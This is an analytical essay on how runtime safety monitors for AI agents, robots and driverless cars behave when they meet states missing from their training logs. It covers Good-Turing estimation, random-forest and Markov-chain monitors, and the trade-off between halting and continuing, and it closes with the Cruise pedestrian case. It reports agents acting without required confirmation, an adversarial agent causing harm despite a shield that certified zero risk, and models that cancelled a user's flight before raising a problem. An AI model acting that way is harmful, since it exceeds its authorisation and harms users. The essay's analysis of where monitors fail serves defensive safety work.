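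Pananjady and colleagues show that the Good-Turing estimate can be badly wrong for a "sticky" Markov chain. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability 1 − p, and otherwise jumps to a state drawn at random from a very large set. With a million equally likely states, p = 0.01 and a log of 10,000 steps, the chain jumps about 100 times. It therefore visits roughly 100 states, and the true probability of the unseen states is 99.99%. A state is seen exactly once only if it lasts for a single step, which happens about once in such a log, so the Good-Turing estimate of that probability is around 1/10,000, or 0.01%.

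A longer log doesn't necessarily fix this. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the expected estimate in this chain never exceeds p for a log of any length. The true missing mass stays at or above 75% for any p up to 0.25, provided the number of states is large compared with the number of steps.

The proposed remedy, WingIt, ignores nearby steps and checks whether the state at each step occurs again at least τ steps earlier or later. If it doesn't, the step counts as a discovery. The estimate is the share of steps that are discoveries. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary Good-Turing estimate.

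In the twelve-step log A A B B A C C C A B B A, no state occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. WingIt with τ = 3 counts each step that has no other occurrence of its state at least three steps away. All three C steps count and no A or B step does, so the estimate is 3/12, or 25%. The calculation is fast even for long logs because it needs only the first and last position of each state.

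The window should be long compared with the chain's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which its starting point no longer matters much. The error then depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of steps divided by the mixing time. A robot that records one step per second for 30 days produces about 2.6 million steps. If its situation takes a day to become unrelated to where it started, those steps are equivalent to about 30 independent observations. No estimator can improve on WingIt's worst-case error by more than a logarithmic factor. The error bound also doesn't depend on the number of states, which is useful because the designer doesn't know that number.

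With a small change, WingIt can also estimate the probability of states that appear only rarely in the log. The modified version checks whether a state occurs at most ζ times outside the window, rather than whether it occurs there at all. With ζ = 9, for example, it estimates the fraction of time the agent will spend in states visited fewer than ten times in the log. The bound on the squared error grows in proportion to ζ + 1.

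WingIt suits a system that runs for months without a reset, because it estimates the long-run share of time spent in unseen states. Its guarantee requires a chain that can keep moving among all its states. A chain doesn't meet that condition if it has a "violated" state it can never leave, like the one Dhodapkar and Pishori built for office tasks, unless each run restarts it. The guarantee also assumes that the designer chose the window without looking at the data, but a suitable window depends on the mixing time, which is usually unknown.

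For an agent that works in separate runs, leaving out whole episodes is simpler because it removes all the related steps together and needs no window. But episodes can also be related. If engineers record the same task five times, a state that this task always produces appears in five episodes and never enters K₁, even if no other task would produce it. To estimate what happens on a new task, they should leave out all the episodes of one task at a time.

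### SMARLA's "few" unseen states

Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the continue policy because there were "only a few unseen abstract states", but they give no count. The phrase could mean a few in each episode or a few across the whole test. The difference may be small for a monitor that continues, but under a halt policy, the agent would never finish a run if every episode contained a few unseen states.

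Their published totals do limit how high the Good-Turing estimate could be, because K₁ can't exceed the number of abstract states in the log.

| Task | Logged episodes | Abstract states | Highest possible K₁/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2,200 | 1,659 | 0.75 |
| Car on a hill | 2,200 | 13,171 | 5.99 |
| Highway driving | 4,000 | 136 | 0.03 |

In the highway task, unseen states must have been rare. Even if each of the 136 states had occurred in only one episode, the estimate would be 34 new states per 1,000 episodes. Most of these states probably recurred many times, which would make the estimate lower. Unseen states could have been much more common in the car-on-the-hill task. If one in six of its states occurred in only one episode, the next episode would be expected to contain about one new state, and a halt policy could stop a large share of runs. Anyone with the log could compute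 the actual figure in a few minutes.

The test setup also made low counts more likely. For each task, Zolfagharian and colleagues ran 1,000 new episodes with the same agent and simulator that had produced the log. This matches the Good-Turing assumption that new episodes come from the same source as earlier ones. Their remark is therefore evidence about gaps in a finite log, not about how often unseen states appear in a new setting, such as when a robot moves to a different house. The counts also depend on the chosen bucket widths.

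### Replaying the runs of language-model agents

Cho and colleagues provide numbers, but for a slightly different measure called *replay fitness*. They built each model from 80% of a dataset's runs and replayed the other 20% through it. Replay fitness is the share of steps for which the model has a defined transition from its current state, averaged over the replayed runs. For example, a run has a fitness of 0.96 if the model can follow 48 of its 50 steps.

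These are the results for the eight datasets of real runs with labelled outcomes, next to those of the RPNI algorithm, which merges far fewer moments:

| Dataset | States | Replay fitness | RPNI states | RPNI replay fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 25 | 0.999 | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 25 | 1.000 | 382 | 1.000 |
| Desktop tasks (AgentNet) | 25 | 1.000 | 62,495 | 0.742 |
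| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 27 | 0.997 | 38,232 | 0.706 |
| Airline customer service (tau2-bench) | 18 | 1.000 | 6,506 | 0.844 |
| Retail customer service (tau2-bench) | 19 | 1.000 | 14,249 | 0.837 |
| Telecom customer service (tau2-bench) | 43 | 1.000 | 63,897 | 0.491 |
| Safety benchmark (ATBench) | 15 | 1.000 | 899 | 0.984 |

Steps with no defined transition are very rare with the small models, but with RPNI they make up about half the steps in a new telecom run, so halting at each one would stop almost every run.

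Replay fitness is based on transitions rather than states. An unseen state always produces an undefined transition, because no logged transition leads to it, but so can two familiar states in an unfamiliar order. Cho and colleagues also delete most transitions that occur only once in the training runs, so a step can count as undefined even though the log contains it. The share of undefined steps is therefore an upper limit on the share of steps that enter an unseen state.

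Even a tiny share of undefined steps can affect many runs. The coding agent's runs average 87 steps, so a fitness of 0.999 corresponds to roughly 0.09 undefined steps per run. If these were spread evenly, a monitor that halted on every undefined transition would stop about one run in eleven. It would stop fewer if it halted only on unseen states, or if the undefined steps clustered in a few runs. A fitness of 1.000 is rounded, so up to one step in 2,000 could still be undefined.

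In the three customer-service datasets, four language models worked on the same tasks, and Cho and colleagues split the runs at random. Nearly every held-out run must therefore have had a run of the same task in the training data. The high fitness on these datasets is good evidence that the models can follow repeat attempts at a task, but much weaker evidence that they can follow attempts at new tasks.

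### How new states appear as the log grows

For the coding agent, replay fitness first reached 0.99 after 240 of the 1,600 training runs. On two smaller datasets, fitness reached 0.99 sooner, after 40 of 400 coding runs and 20 of 400 web browsing runs. Fitness rises quickly because common steps dominate the average. The coding agent's main cycle of searching, editing and executing was in place after 80 runs.

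Rare commands kept adding new states until about 1,200 runs, five times as many as it took to reach a fitness of 0.99. An engineer who stopped recording when the fitness curve flattened would have deployed a monitor that lacked several states. The number of states that occur in only one run is a better signal of when to stop recording, because it stays high while rare states are still appearing.

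The last 400 runs apparently added no new state. If new states appeared in 0.75% of runs, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 400, so they could still be appearing several times per thousand runs. Even this estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the 400 runs were chosen after the fact.

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs are enough to observe every transition. A transition that appears in a run with probability p is absent from N independent runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e⁻ᴺᵖ. With r transitions, the chance that at least one is absent is at most r times that. To keep it below δ, the log needs:

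N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

The coding agent's model has 51 transitions. If each has a probability of at least 0.01 per run and δ is 5%, then N = ln(51/0.05)/0.01, or about 693 runs. Runs are not fully independent in practice, and Cho and colleagues found that this raised the number needed by about 11% on average. The same increase here would bring the total to roughly 770 runs.

They delete transitions that occur only once, which raises the requirement further because a transition usually has to occur twice to stay in the model. By the same reasoning, it would take about 930 independent runs for each transition to appear in at least two.

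The more important limit is the assumed minimum probability of 0.01. The bound provides no assurance about rarer transitions, and the number of runs grows in inverse proportion to p:

| Lowest probability per run | Runs needed for 51 transitions at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 69,000 |

The number of transitions matters far less because it appears inside a logarithm. Doubling it to 102 would raise the first figure only to 762. So logs of a few thousand runs can cover an agent's ordinary behaviour well, but they can't rule out a rare and dangerous transition.

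### A different agent, and rates outside benchmarks

All these estimates apply to the agent that produced the log. When Cho and colleagues built a customer-service model from one language model's runs and replayed another's runs on it, average fitness was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The airline figure means about one step in 26 was undefined. Most of the undefined steps were probably new transitions between known states, because the language models used nearly the same set of states. In telecom, each language model's runs produced 40 or 41 states and all four together produced 43, so a monitor built from one language model's log would lack two or three states that the others reach.

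The gap can be much wider than it was among these four models, which shared the same tools and tasks. The scripted agent that Baheri and Wei logged never changed permissions in the production directory before it had confirmation. In the same file system, a small language model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, set to pick its most likely output) tried to make this change without confirmation at the start of every episode. Baheri and Wei also tested a shield that assigned zero probability to anything absent from the log. With this shield in place, an adversarial agent caused harm with probability 1, although the shield had certified a risk of zero.

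None of these three groups measured a system in ordinary use, so their numbers can't be applied to a robot in someone's home or a driverless car in traffic, where the surroundings vary more and nobody resets the task.

In the operating records of such systems, the number of requests for help could be higher or lower than the number of unseen states. A driverless car may ask a remote operator for help at a blocked road, a situation that its log contains many times, and it may also drive through an unseen state without asking.

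## Continuing: what a monitor predicts when a state is missing from its model

The instruction to ignore an unseen state leads to a different calculation in each kind of monitor. Suppose the household robot takes its first trip to the porch with the stove on, and the log lacks that state. The monitor's last forecast, from when the robot was still in the kitchen, was a 2% risk of reaching the unsafe state. Four common designs would now report very different risks:

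| Design | Risk reported on the porch | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest over visited states | 2% | The last forecast, unchanged |
| Markov chain with plain frequencies | 0%, or no answer | An empty row of counts |
| Markov chain with smoothing | 33% | The number of possible next states |
| Nearest known state | Anything from 0% to 100% | The neighbour that the rule picks |

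None of these figures rests on data about the porch.

### Random forests keep their last forecast

The only input to SMARLA's random forest is a list of ones and zeros that records which known abstract states the episode has visited so far. An unseen state has no position in that list, so when the agent enters one, the list and the forecast stay the same. The forecast can change only when the agent enters a known state for the first time in that episode.

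Zolfagharian and colleagues don't describe this effect, but it follows directly from their design. It is hard to notice from outside because the list also stays the same when the agent returns to a known state it has already visited. A flat forecast can therefore mean either that the agent is revisiting known states or that it has spent a long time in states missing from the log.

The monitor's confidence interval also stays the same. SMARLA raises the alarm when the upper end of a 95% interval around the forecast reaches 50%. It computes the interval as the average ± 1.96σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' estimates and m is the number of trees. If the list doesn't change, neither do the estimates or the interval. The interval measures how precisely the trees estimate their average, not how much information the log contains about the situation. If σ is 0.3, the interval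 is about ±6 percentage points with 100 trees and ±2 with 1,000, even though both forests were trained on the same log.

In the version of SMARLA that counts how often an episode visits each state, returning to a known state changes the counts, but entering an unseen state still doesn't. The total count is then lower than the number of steps taken. A drive that has spent 10 of its first 20 steps in unseen states has only 10 recorded visits, like an ordinary drive at step 10. The monitor will overestimate the risk if its forecast normally falls as safe visits accumulate, and will warn late if the forecast normally rises before a crash.

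### An episode with no known states

An agent could also start in an unseen state and never reach a known one. The list would then remain all zeros, and the forest would return the same forecast at every step, whatever the agent did. No training episode has such a list, because the positions correspond to states in the log and every logged episode visits at least one of them. The forecast is therefore a by-product of how the trees happened to split the training data. If the interval's upper end is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm at the first step of every such episode. Otherwise it never raises one, even in an episode that ends in a crash.

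This is again a deduction, but a finding by Zolfagharian and colleagues suggests which outcome to expect. With visit counts and very wide buckets, the highway forecast started above the threshold, so a nearly empty list produced a high forecast. The researchers then added a rule that the bucket width must keep the forecast at the start of an episode below the threshold.

That rule makes sense for ordinary drives, since otherwise each would begin with a false alarm. But it selects monitors that predict safety from a nearly empty list, and such a monitor will probably do the same for an empty one. This isn't certain, because the first forecast of a normal drive uses a list with one visited state, which may change the forest's prediction, and Zolfagharian and colleagues applied the rule only to the version with counts. A builder can check a particular monitor in seconds by passing it a list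 of zeros.

### How SMARLA performed while ignoring unseen states

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA with the continue policy on 1,000 new episodes per task. They let every episode run to its end, even after an alarm, to check whether the alarm was right.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | False-positive rate | Average step of the alarm | Steps left before the violation, average (minimum) |
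|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 1% | 41 | 105 (67) |
| Car on a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 0.2% | 21 | 74 (57) |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4.8% | 4 | 3 (1) |

These figures use the upper end of the confidence interval, which gives the earliest alarms. Using the average forecast instead reduced false alarms to 2 for the cart, 1 for the car on the hill and 40 on the highway, but delayed the alarms for the cart and the car on the hill.

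The first two results had no misses in 99 and 132 violations, so the true miss rates are probably below about 3% and 2%. The car on the hill is the more interesting case for the continue policy, because its log could have left many states unseen. If it did, ignoring them caused no visible harm, plausibly because a car rolling towards the left border passes through many narrow groups in a row. If one group is missing from the log, its neighbours still show where the car is heading.

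It is unclear how much this supports the continue policy, because Zolfagharian and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for episodes with unseen states. A monitor could catch every violation simply because unseen states were rare or came after the alarm. The test would have been more informative if they had deleted some known states from the monitor's list and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

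The highway result is much weaker. SMARLA missed 19 of 59 crashes, and if the 40 it predicted were its only correct alarms, more than half of its alarms were false. Most of these errors probably involved states already in the monitor's model, because unseen states must have been rare in this task. Zolfagharian and colleagues suspected that the ones and zeros carried too little information, and switching to visit counts helped. The macro F1-score, which combines results for safe and unsafe drives, levelled off at about 85% with ones and zeros but reached 92% by step 20 with counts. However, false alarms also rose from 46 to 67.

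A frozen forecast would do the most damage early in an episode, or just before an alarm is due if the warning time is short. Accuracy was low at the start of an episode and rose sharply once the list had filled up a little, at around steps 30 to 40 for the cart, 15 to 45 for the car on the hill and 2 to 5 on the highway. An unseen state before that point freezes a forecast the forest made from very little information. On the highway, three steps in unseen states just before the alarm was due would use up the average warning time, while the car on the hill would still have more than fifty steps left.

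### Markov chains with plain frequencies

A Markov chain forecasts from the current state alone, so it can't fall back on the earlier part of the episode as a forest does. With plain frequencies, each transition probability is one count divided by another. For an unseen state, both counts are zero, so the probability is undefined and the programmer has to decide what to put in the table.

A natural way to write the code is dangerous because it can rate an unseen state as safe. *Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), an earlier version of ProbGuard, starts with a table of zeros and fills in a row only if its total count is above zero. It smooths the counts first, which normally prevents empty rows. Without smoothing, the row for an unseen state would stay at zero. No route would lead out of that state, so a program that adds up the probabilities of all routes to the unsafe state would get zero.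 The robot on the porch would receive the lowest possible risk because nobody had recorded it there.

Plain frequencies also set the probability of every unseen transition to zero, which can make the forecast for a known state very wrong. Suppose the robot is in a waiting state, and at each step it moves to danger with probability 0.001, moves to safety with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays. It will end up in danger half the time. But 500 logged steps in that state have a 37% chance of containing neither exit. In the resulting chain, the robot would wait forever, and the forecast risk would be 0% instead of 50%.

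*On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) describes the problem using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If a possible outcome is missing from the sample, the plain frequency estimate has infinite error on this measure, however small the outcome's true probability. Baheri and Wei tested a shield that treated estimated probabilities as exact, and it certified zero risk and failed for this reason.

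Even so, Wang and colleagues use plain frequencies when they apply ProbGuard to self-driving cars. In that model, a car stays in the same abstract state from one step to the next more than 99.9% of the time, and moves between states have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Smoothing, which adds 1 to every count, distorts such small probabilities. For example, if a state has 10,000 visits and four possible next states, and the log never shows a move to one of them, smoothing estimates that move's probability at 1/10,004. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is about ten times too high. Over 1,000 steps, the estimated chance of making the move is then nearly 10%, when the true chance is about 1%.

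Wang and colleagues also calculated the factor by which errors in the transition probabilities can grow in the final forecast. With smoothing, it was at most 481 in the household tasks but between 10 million and 100 million in driving, so their strongest guarantee would need an impractical number of driving episodes. With plain frequencies, a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored needs between 185 and 1,016 episodes, but the model again treats anything missing from the log as impossible.

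One of their driving scenarios, a left turn, shows how an ordinary state can be missing. Wang and Sun list the estimated collision risk by whether a road user with priority is ahead and whether the car is moving or has almost stopped:

| | Car almost stopped | Car moving |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with priority ahead | 47.15% | 41.58% |
| Vehicle with priority ahead | Not listed | 56.78% |

The missing combination is a car that has stopped for a vehicle with priority, as a careful driver would. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and the state may have been left out of the published list. But if it was absent from the log, the car would enter an unseen state by yielding correctly. If the monitor treated the empty row as zero, its forecast would fall from 57% to 0% as the car braked. Some fall would be reasonable, but this one would happen even if braking made the car no safer.

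### What smoothing supplies when there are no visits

For household tasks, ProbGuard smooths its counts. Let n(s) be the number of logged moves from state s, n(s, t) the number of those that went to state t, and k the number of next states that the designer considers possible from s. The estimated probability of moving from s to t is:

P(s → t) = (n(s, t) + α) / (n(s) + αk)

Wang and colleagues set α to 1. If the log contains no visits to s, both counts are zero and the formula becomes α/(αk), or 1/k. Every possible next state therefore gets the same probability, whatever the value of α.

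On the porch with the stove on, the robot has four possible next states if only one fact can change at a time. It can stay out, go back to the kitchen, remain out while someone switches off the stove, or pass the ten-minute limit. Only the last is unsafe, so the estimated risk at the next step is 25%. This number comes from counting the options, so it would be the same for a robot that always returns within a minute and for one that never returns. If the designer split the safe options more finely, giving eight next states with only one unsafe, the estimate would fall to 12.5% with no new information about the porch.

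The forecast probability of ever reaching the unsafe state is higher, because the robot may stay out for several steps. Suppose for simplicity that the danger ends once the robot is back or the stove is off. Staying out then only delays the outcome, and the three other moves are equally likely, so the risk is one in three.

Adding a constant has a theoretical justification. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that it gives the best possible predictions, on average, if the true probabilities were themselves drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. With α = 1, every combination of probabilities for the next states is equally plausible before any data arrive. If there are four possible next states, that implies a one-in-eight chance that a robot on the porch is more likely than not to pass the time limit at its next step. Few designers would believe this about a product ready for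 sale. They could add a smaller constant for the unsafe state, but then the forecast on the porch would depend on the constant they chose.

The guess's effect on the estimate shrinks fairly quickly as data accumulate. If the robot makes 10 logged moves from the porch and none leads to the unsafe state, the estimated risk at the next step falls from 25% to 1/14, or about 7%. It is about 3% after 30 such moves and 1% after 100.

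The rest of the monitor handles a guess in the same way as a well-supported estimate. Wang and Sun give the example of a household robot that might heat a fork in a microwave. Once the fork is inside, their learned chain gives a 34% chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state, in which the microwave is on. The monitor compares this figure, which comes from logged behaviour, with the same threshold as the 33% for the porch, which comes from the number of next states.

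A smoothed chain can therefore intervene at an unseen state even though nobody chose a halt policy. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. On the porch that probability is 67%, so a threshold of 0.7 triggers an intervention and a threshold of 0.5 doesn't. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore also deciding what happens at unseen states, probably without realising it. If the intervention is a stop, the agent finishes less work, as Wang and colleagues found in their household tests.

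Smoothing also lets an unseen state affect forecasts before the agent reaches it. Suppose "stove on, robot in the kitchen" has three possible next states, including the porch, and none of the 60 logged moves from it led to the porch. The smoothed chance of moving to the porch next is 1/63, or 1.6%. Multiplying this by the one-in-three risk on the porch adds about 0.5 percentage points to the forecast in the kitchen, while plain frequencies would add nothing.

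All of this depends on the designer's list of possible moves. Wang and Sun smooth only over moves that the designer has marked as valid, and their algorithm ignores any others in the log. If the designer assumes that the stove can't come on while the robot is out, the algorithm won't count logged cases of a visitor turning it on, and the estimated probability of that move will stay at zero however often it happens.

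### What ProbGuard does outside its learned states

ProbGuard applies the 1/k rule to an unseen state only if that state is in its table, and descriptions differ on which states the table includes. Wang and Sun's algorithm uses a table with a fixed number of states and smooths over all of them, so a valid state with no visits gets a row of equal probabilities. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the states as all combinations of the facts, but their learning algorithm keeps only those that occur in the recorded episodes, so an unseen state has no row to smooth.

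Neither version includes an instruction for a state outside the learned chain. The monitor checks whether the chain satisfies the safety requirement from the current state, and this check has no defined result when the chain doesn't contain that state.

ProbGuard calculates the forecast for every known state in advance and looks it up during the run, which cuts the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to between 5 and 8 for small models. If a lookup fails, what happens next depends on the code. The program might return "safe" by default, which amounts to a continue policy, return "unsafe" by default, which amounts to an intervention, or crash. A crash could stop the agent, or it could stop only the monitor and leave the agent running unwatched. Anyone who builds or audits such a monitor should find the code that handles failed lookups and test it with a state that the log lacks.

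### Using the nearest known state

A monitor can also use the forecast for the known abstract state that most resembles the unseen one. This often seems reasonable for Q-value buckets. In the earlier cart example with narrow buckets, the unseen state (14, 10) was next to the logged state (13, 9), and the underlying Q-values differed by less than 0.1. Much of the novelty in such a system comes from where the bucket edges lie, and using a neighbour's forecast removes this source of novelty.

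Some abstractions automatically assign every new internal state to a known abstract state, so they never produce an unseen one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, study networks that process a text word by word and update an internal state after each word. They sort the internal states from the training texts into a chosen number of clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. They then learn a probabilistic model from the sequences of clusters. With two clusters, for example, a nine-word film review becomes three steps in cluster 1 and six in cluster 0, followed by the label "positive".

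Dong and colleagues' models agreed with the network's own output more than 90% of the time on average on real-world data, compared with less than 60% for an earlier method. They state that their approach assumes nearby internal states behave similarly. But k-means assigns a new state to the nearest cluster, however far away it is. If the centres are at 0 and 10, new values of 11 and 1,000 both go to the cluster at 10. *DeepCruiser* (2018), a testing tool for the same kind of network, divides the internal states into a grid instead. A new input can then land in a cell that no training input reached, so the designer has a chance to notice it. A designer who prefers clusters can get the same benefit by setting a maximum distance, beyond which a situation counts as unseen.

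Distance is harder to define when states are lists of facts. The unseen porch state differs by one fact from each of three others. In the first, the robot is in the kitchen and the forecast is 2%. In the second, the stove is off and the forecast is close to zero. In the third, ten minutes have passed and the state is already unsafe. A rule that counts differing facts treats all three as equally near, so its prediction depends on how it breaks ties.

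A single fact can also determine whether an action is allowed or harmful, as confirmation does in Baheri and Wei's file system. A nearest-state rule that ignored that fact would treat an unauthorised change as authorised.

The two states need to behave alike. In *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022), two situations may share an abstract state if their rewards are close and they lead to each abstract state with similar probabilities. For a safety monitor, the reward condition becomes a requirement that both situations are currently safe or both are unsafe. This definition is a good test for pairs of states with enough data. The log has no data for estimating those probabilities for an unseen state, so the monitor has to infer similar behaviour from similar descriptions.

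Even similar states can produce a bad forecast when they share data. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with three states in a row, the last of which is the goal. The first two are similar enough to merge with little loss if the true probabilities are known. R-Max, a standard learning algorithm, has to learn them by trying each action in the merged state. It repeats "left", "right" and "stay" in an order that never takes it to the goal, so its learned model treats the goal as unreachable. If the third state were a hazard, a monitor built from the same data would give it a probability of zero. Forecasts borrowed from a neighbouring state have the same weakness, because they reflect the routes the agent happened to take through that state.

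### When continuing is sound

The continue policy is safest when unseen states are brief, isolated and no more dangerous than their neighbours.

How long a forecast can safely stay frozen depends on how much warning the monitor normally gives. In SMARLA's tests, the shortest warning was 67 steps for the cart, 57 for the car on the hill and one for the highway. A forecast frozen for ten steps would have left plenty of time in the first two tasks, but on the highway even one step could have been too long.

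An unseen state is isolated if the agent soon returns to known states and the visit has no lasting effect that the monitor can't observe. A Markov chain recovers its normal forecast as soon as the agent is back in a known state, and a random forest starts updating again when the agent reaches a new known state. Neither keeps a record of the unseen state, so if the robot knocked a towel onto the stove while it was there, neither forecast would reflect it. A smoothed chain also does worse with several unseen states in a row, because it combines one guess with the next.

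The condition on danger matters most, because even a short visit to an unseen state can make the forecast completely wrong if that state leads straight to harm. Suppose the monitor uses a neighbouring state's probabilities in place of the true ones, and let η be the total absolute difference between the two, summed over all next states. One step in the unseen state can then make the forecast wrong by at most η/2, and T steps by at most Tη/2, by the same argument that Baheri and Wei use for leftover dependence on history. With η = 0.2, one step can shift the forecast by up to 10 percentage points and five steps by up to 50. If the two states have no next states in common, η reaches its maximum of 2, and one step is enough for the true probability of harm to be 100% when the forecast is 0%.

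A designer can check these conditions to some extent by holding back part of the log. In the earlier example of 500 held-out episodes, 150 contained a state missing from the other 1,700. The designer can measure how long the agent stayed in those states and how often they occurred in a row. To test for extra danger, the designer can compare the monitor's forecasts with the outcomes. If the forecasts for the 150 episodes averaged 10%, about 15 should have ended in a violation. Thirty violations would be strong evidence that the monitor's model omitted states that mattered. Fifteen would be reassuring about unseen states common enough to appear in a log of that size, but a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would probably not be among them.

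## Halting: lost work, and stops that are themselves unsafe

A halt policy needs no forecast for an unseen state, so it avoids the frozen or invented numbers that a monitor can produce when it continues. But it also ends runs that would have gone well. It also depends on the stop being harmless, which is doubtful for a car in traffic or an agent halfway through a booking.

### What stopping costs in finished work

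Wang and colleagues measured this loss in tests where an agent built on the language model GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks in a simulated home. In halting mode, ProbGuard ended the run at the first alarm, which comes sooner with a higher threshold. In re-prompting mode, it added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
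| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

The last column is 100% minus the unsafe and completed percentages. This assumes that no run counts as both, which fits the first row, where the two percentages add up to 100%.

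With halting at 0.9, the agent hardly ever did harm, but it finished only about a sixth as much as it did without a monitor. Halting at 0.7 achieved most of the safety gain. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 prevented 2.6 more unsafe runs per hundred but lost almost ten completed ones.

A rule that ignores the forecast and stops the same share of runs at random provides a baseline for these results. At 0.9, only 13% of runs either became unsafe or were completed. Random stopping would have left 5.3% of runs unsafe and 7.7% completed, against ProbGuard's 2.6% and 10.4%. At 0.3, it would have left 31.7% unsafe and 46.4% completed, against 29.2% and 49.0%. The forecasts therefore picked out dangerous runs, but they were only slightly better than chance at 0.3, and a large part of the safety at 0.9 came from stopping nearly all runs.

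Re-prompting at 0.9 left about as many runs without an outcome as halting at 0.5, but it led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones. Much of the downside of halting therefore seems to come from the response to the alarm rather than the alarm itself.

ProbGuard halts on predicted risk, not on novelty. Its smoothed chain can predict a high risk at an unseen state, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Their figures show how much completed work is lost by stopping, but not how many unsafe runs would be prevented by stopping at unseen states. Halting on novelty could be better or worse at stopping the unsafe runs than these forecasts were. If unseen states had no connection with danger, it would do no better than stopping runs at random. Stopping 30% of runs would then lose about 30% of those that would have been completed and prevent about 30% of the unsafe ones.

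Unnecessary halts can do even more harm in driving. Wang and colleagues also ran ProbGuard on simulated drives that ended safely, in six kinds of situation, including lane changes and pedestrian crossings. It raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Higher thresholds also give more warning, and in one collision scenario the average rose from about 13 seconds at 0.3 to about 39 at 0.7. But a car that halted at every alarm would have completed none of the safe drives at 0.7, and each false alarm would have left it stopped in the road.

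### Stopping between two steps

Halting lowers the risk only if harm is less likely after the stop than if the agent had continued. Baheri and Wei assume that a stop is always safe, which is close to true for a program that has not changed anything yet. Someone may be waiting for the result, but the files, accounts and bookings are unchanged.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents refrain from acting when they should. Its 42 simulated environments contain 541 tools, of which 246 look something up, 119 check whether a planned action is valid, and 176 change something. These categories make it easy to check whether an agent can stop without leaving changes half-finished. It can do so at any moment if it has used only the first two kinds of tool.

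Whether an agent can safely stop after making a change depends on whether another change has to follow. In one test task, a user asks a travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next departure, but gives contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven of the 17 models tested cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with neither the old seat nor a new one. The contradiction was in the request from the beginning, so the models could have stopped before cancelling without any loss to the user.

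A monitor can cause the same damage even when the agent makes no mistake. Suppose the log contains no episode in which the agent had cancelled one flight and not yet booked the next, perhaps because the logged agent always booked first. A strict halt policy would then stop the agent between cancelling and booking, because that state is unseen. Databases avoid this problem by undoing a whole group of changes if one fails, but an airline has no obligation to give back a seat that the agent has released.

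Physical systems have in-between states too, such as the household robot's trip to the porch with the stove on. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and shutting down its flight controls would be far more dangerous than almost any unfamiliar situation.

### Fail-operational design and the minimal risk condition

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it becomes safe by shutting down, like a lift whose brakes grip when the power fails. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe state. A driverless car on a motorway needs to be fail-operational because it still has to sense its surroundings, steer and brake to leave the traffic lane. It therefore needs backup sensors, computers and power supplies.

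The car is trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, uses this term in its standard J3016 for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The risk can still be considerable, for instance if the car has stopped just beyond a blind bend.

The wording of newer rules makes this clearer. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. An amendment listed in the regulation database GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate because stopping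 reduces the risk but doesn't necessarily minimise it.

Halting is often a manoeuvre rather than a single action. Pulling over takes many steps, each in some abstract state, and a car that has just met one unseen state may well meet more. If the halt policy also applies during the pullover, the next unseen state could stop the car halfway across a lane. The manoeuvre therefore needs its own rule for unseen states, and its own tests, because an ordinary driving log may contain very few pullovers.

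### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath (*NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order*, Products Liability Law Reporter, 2024). The car stopped and then moved again. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured them (Insurance Journal, 2024).

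The US road-safety regulator NHTSA explains the second movement in its investigation's closing summary, *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). After some collisions, Cruise's collision-detection software could make the car try to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen if the car had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still.

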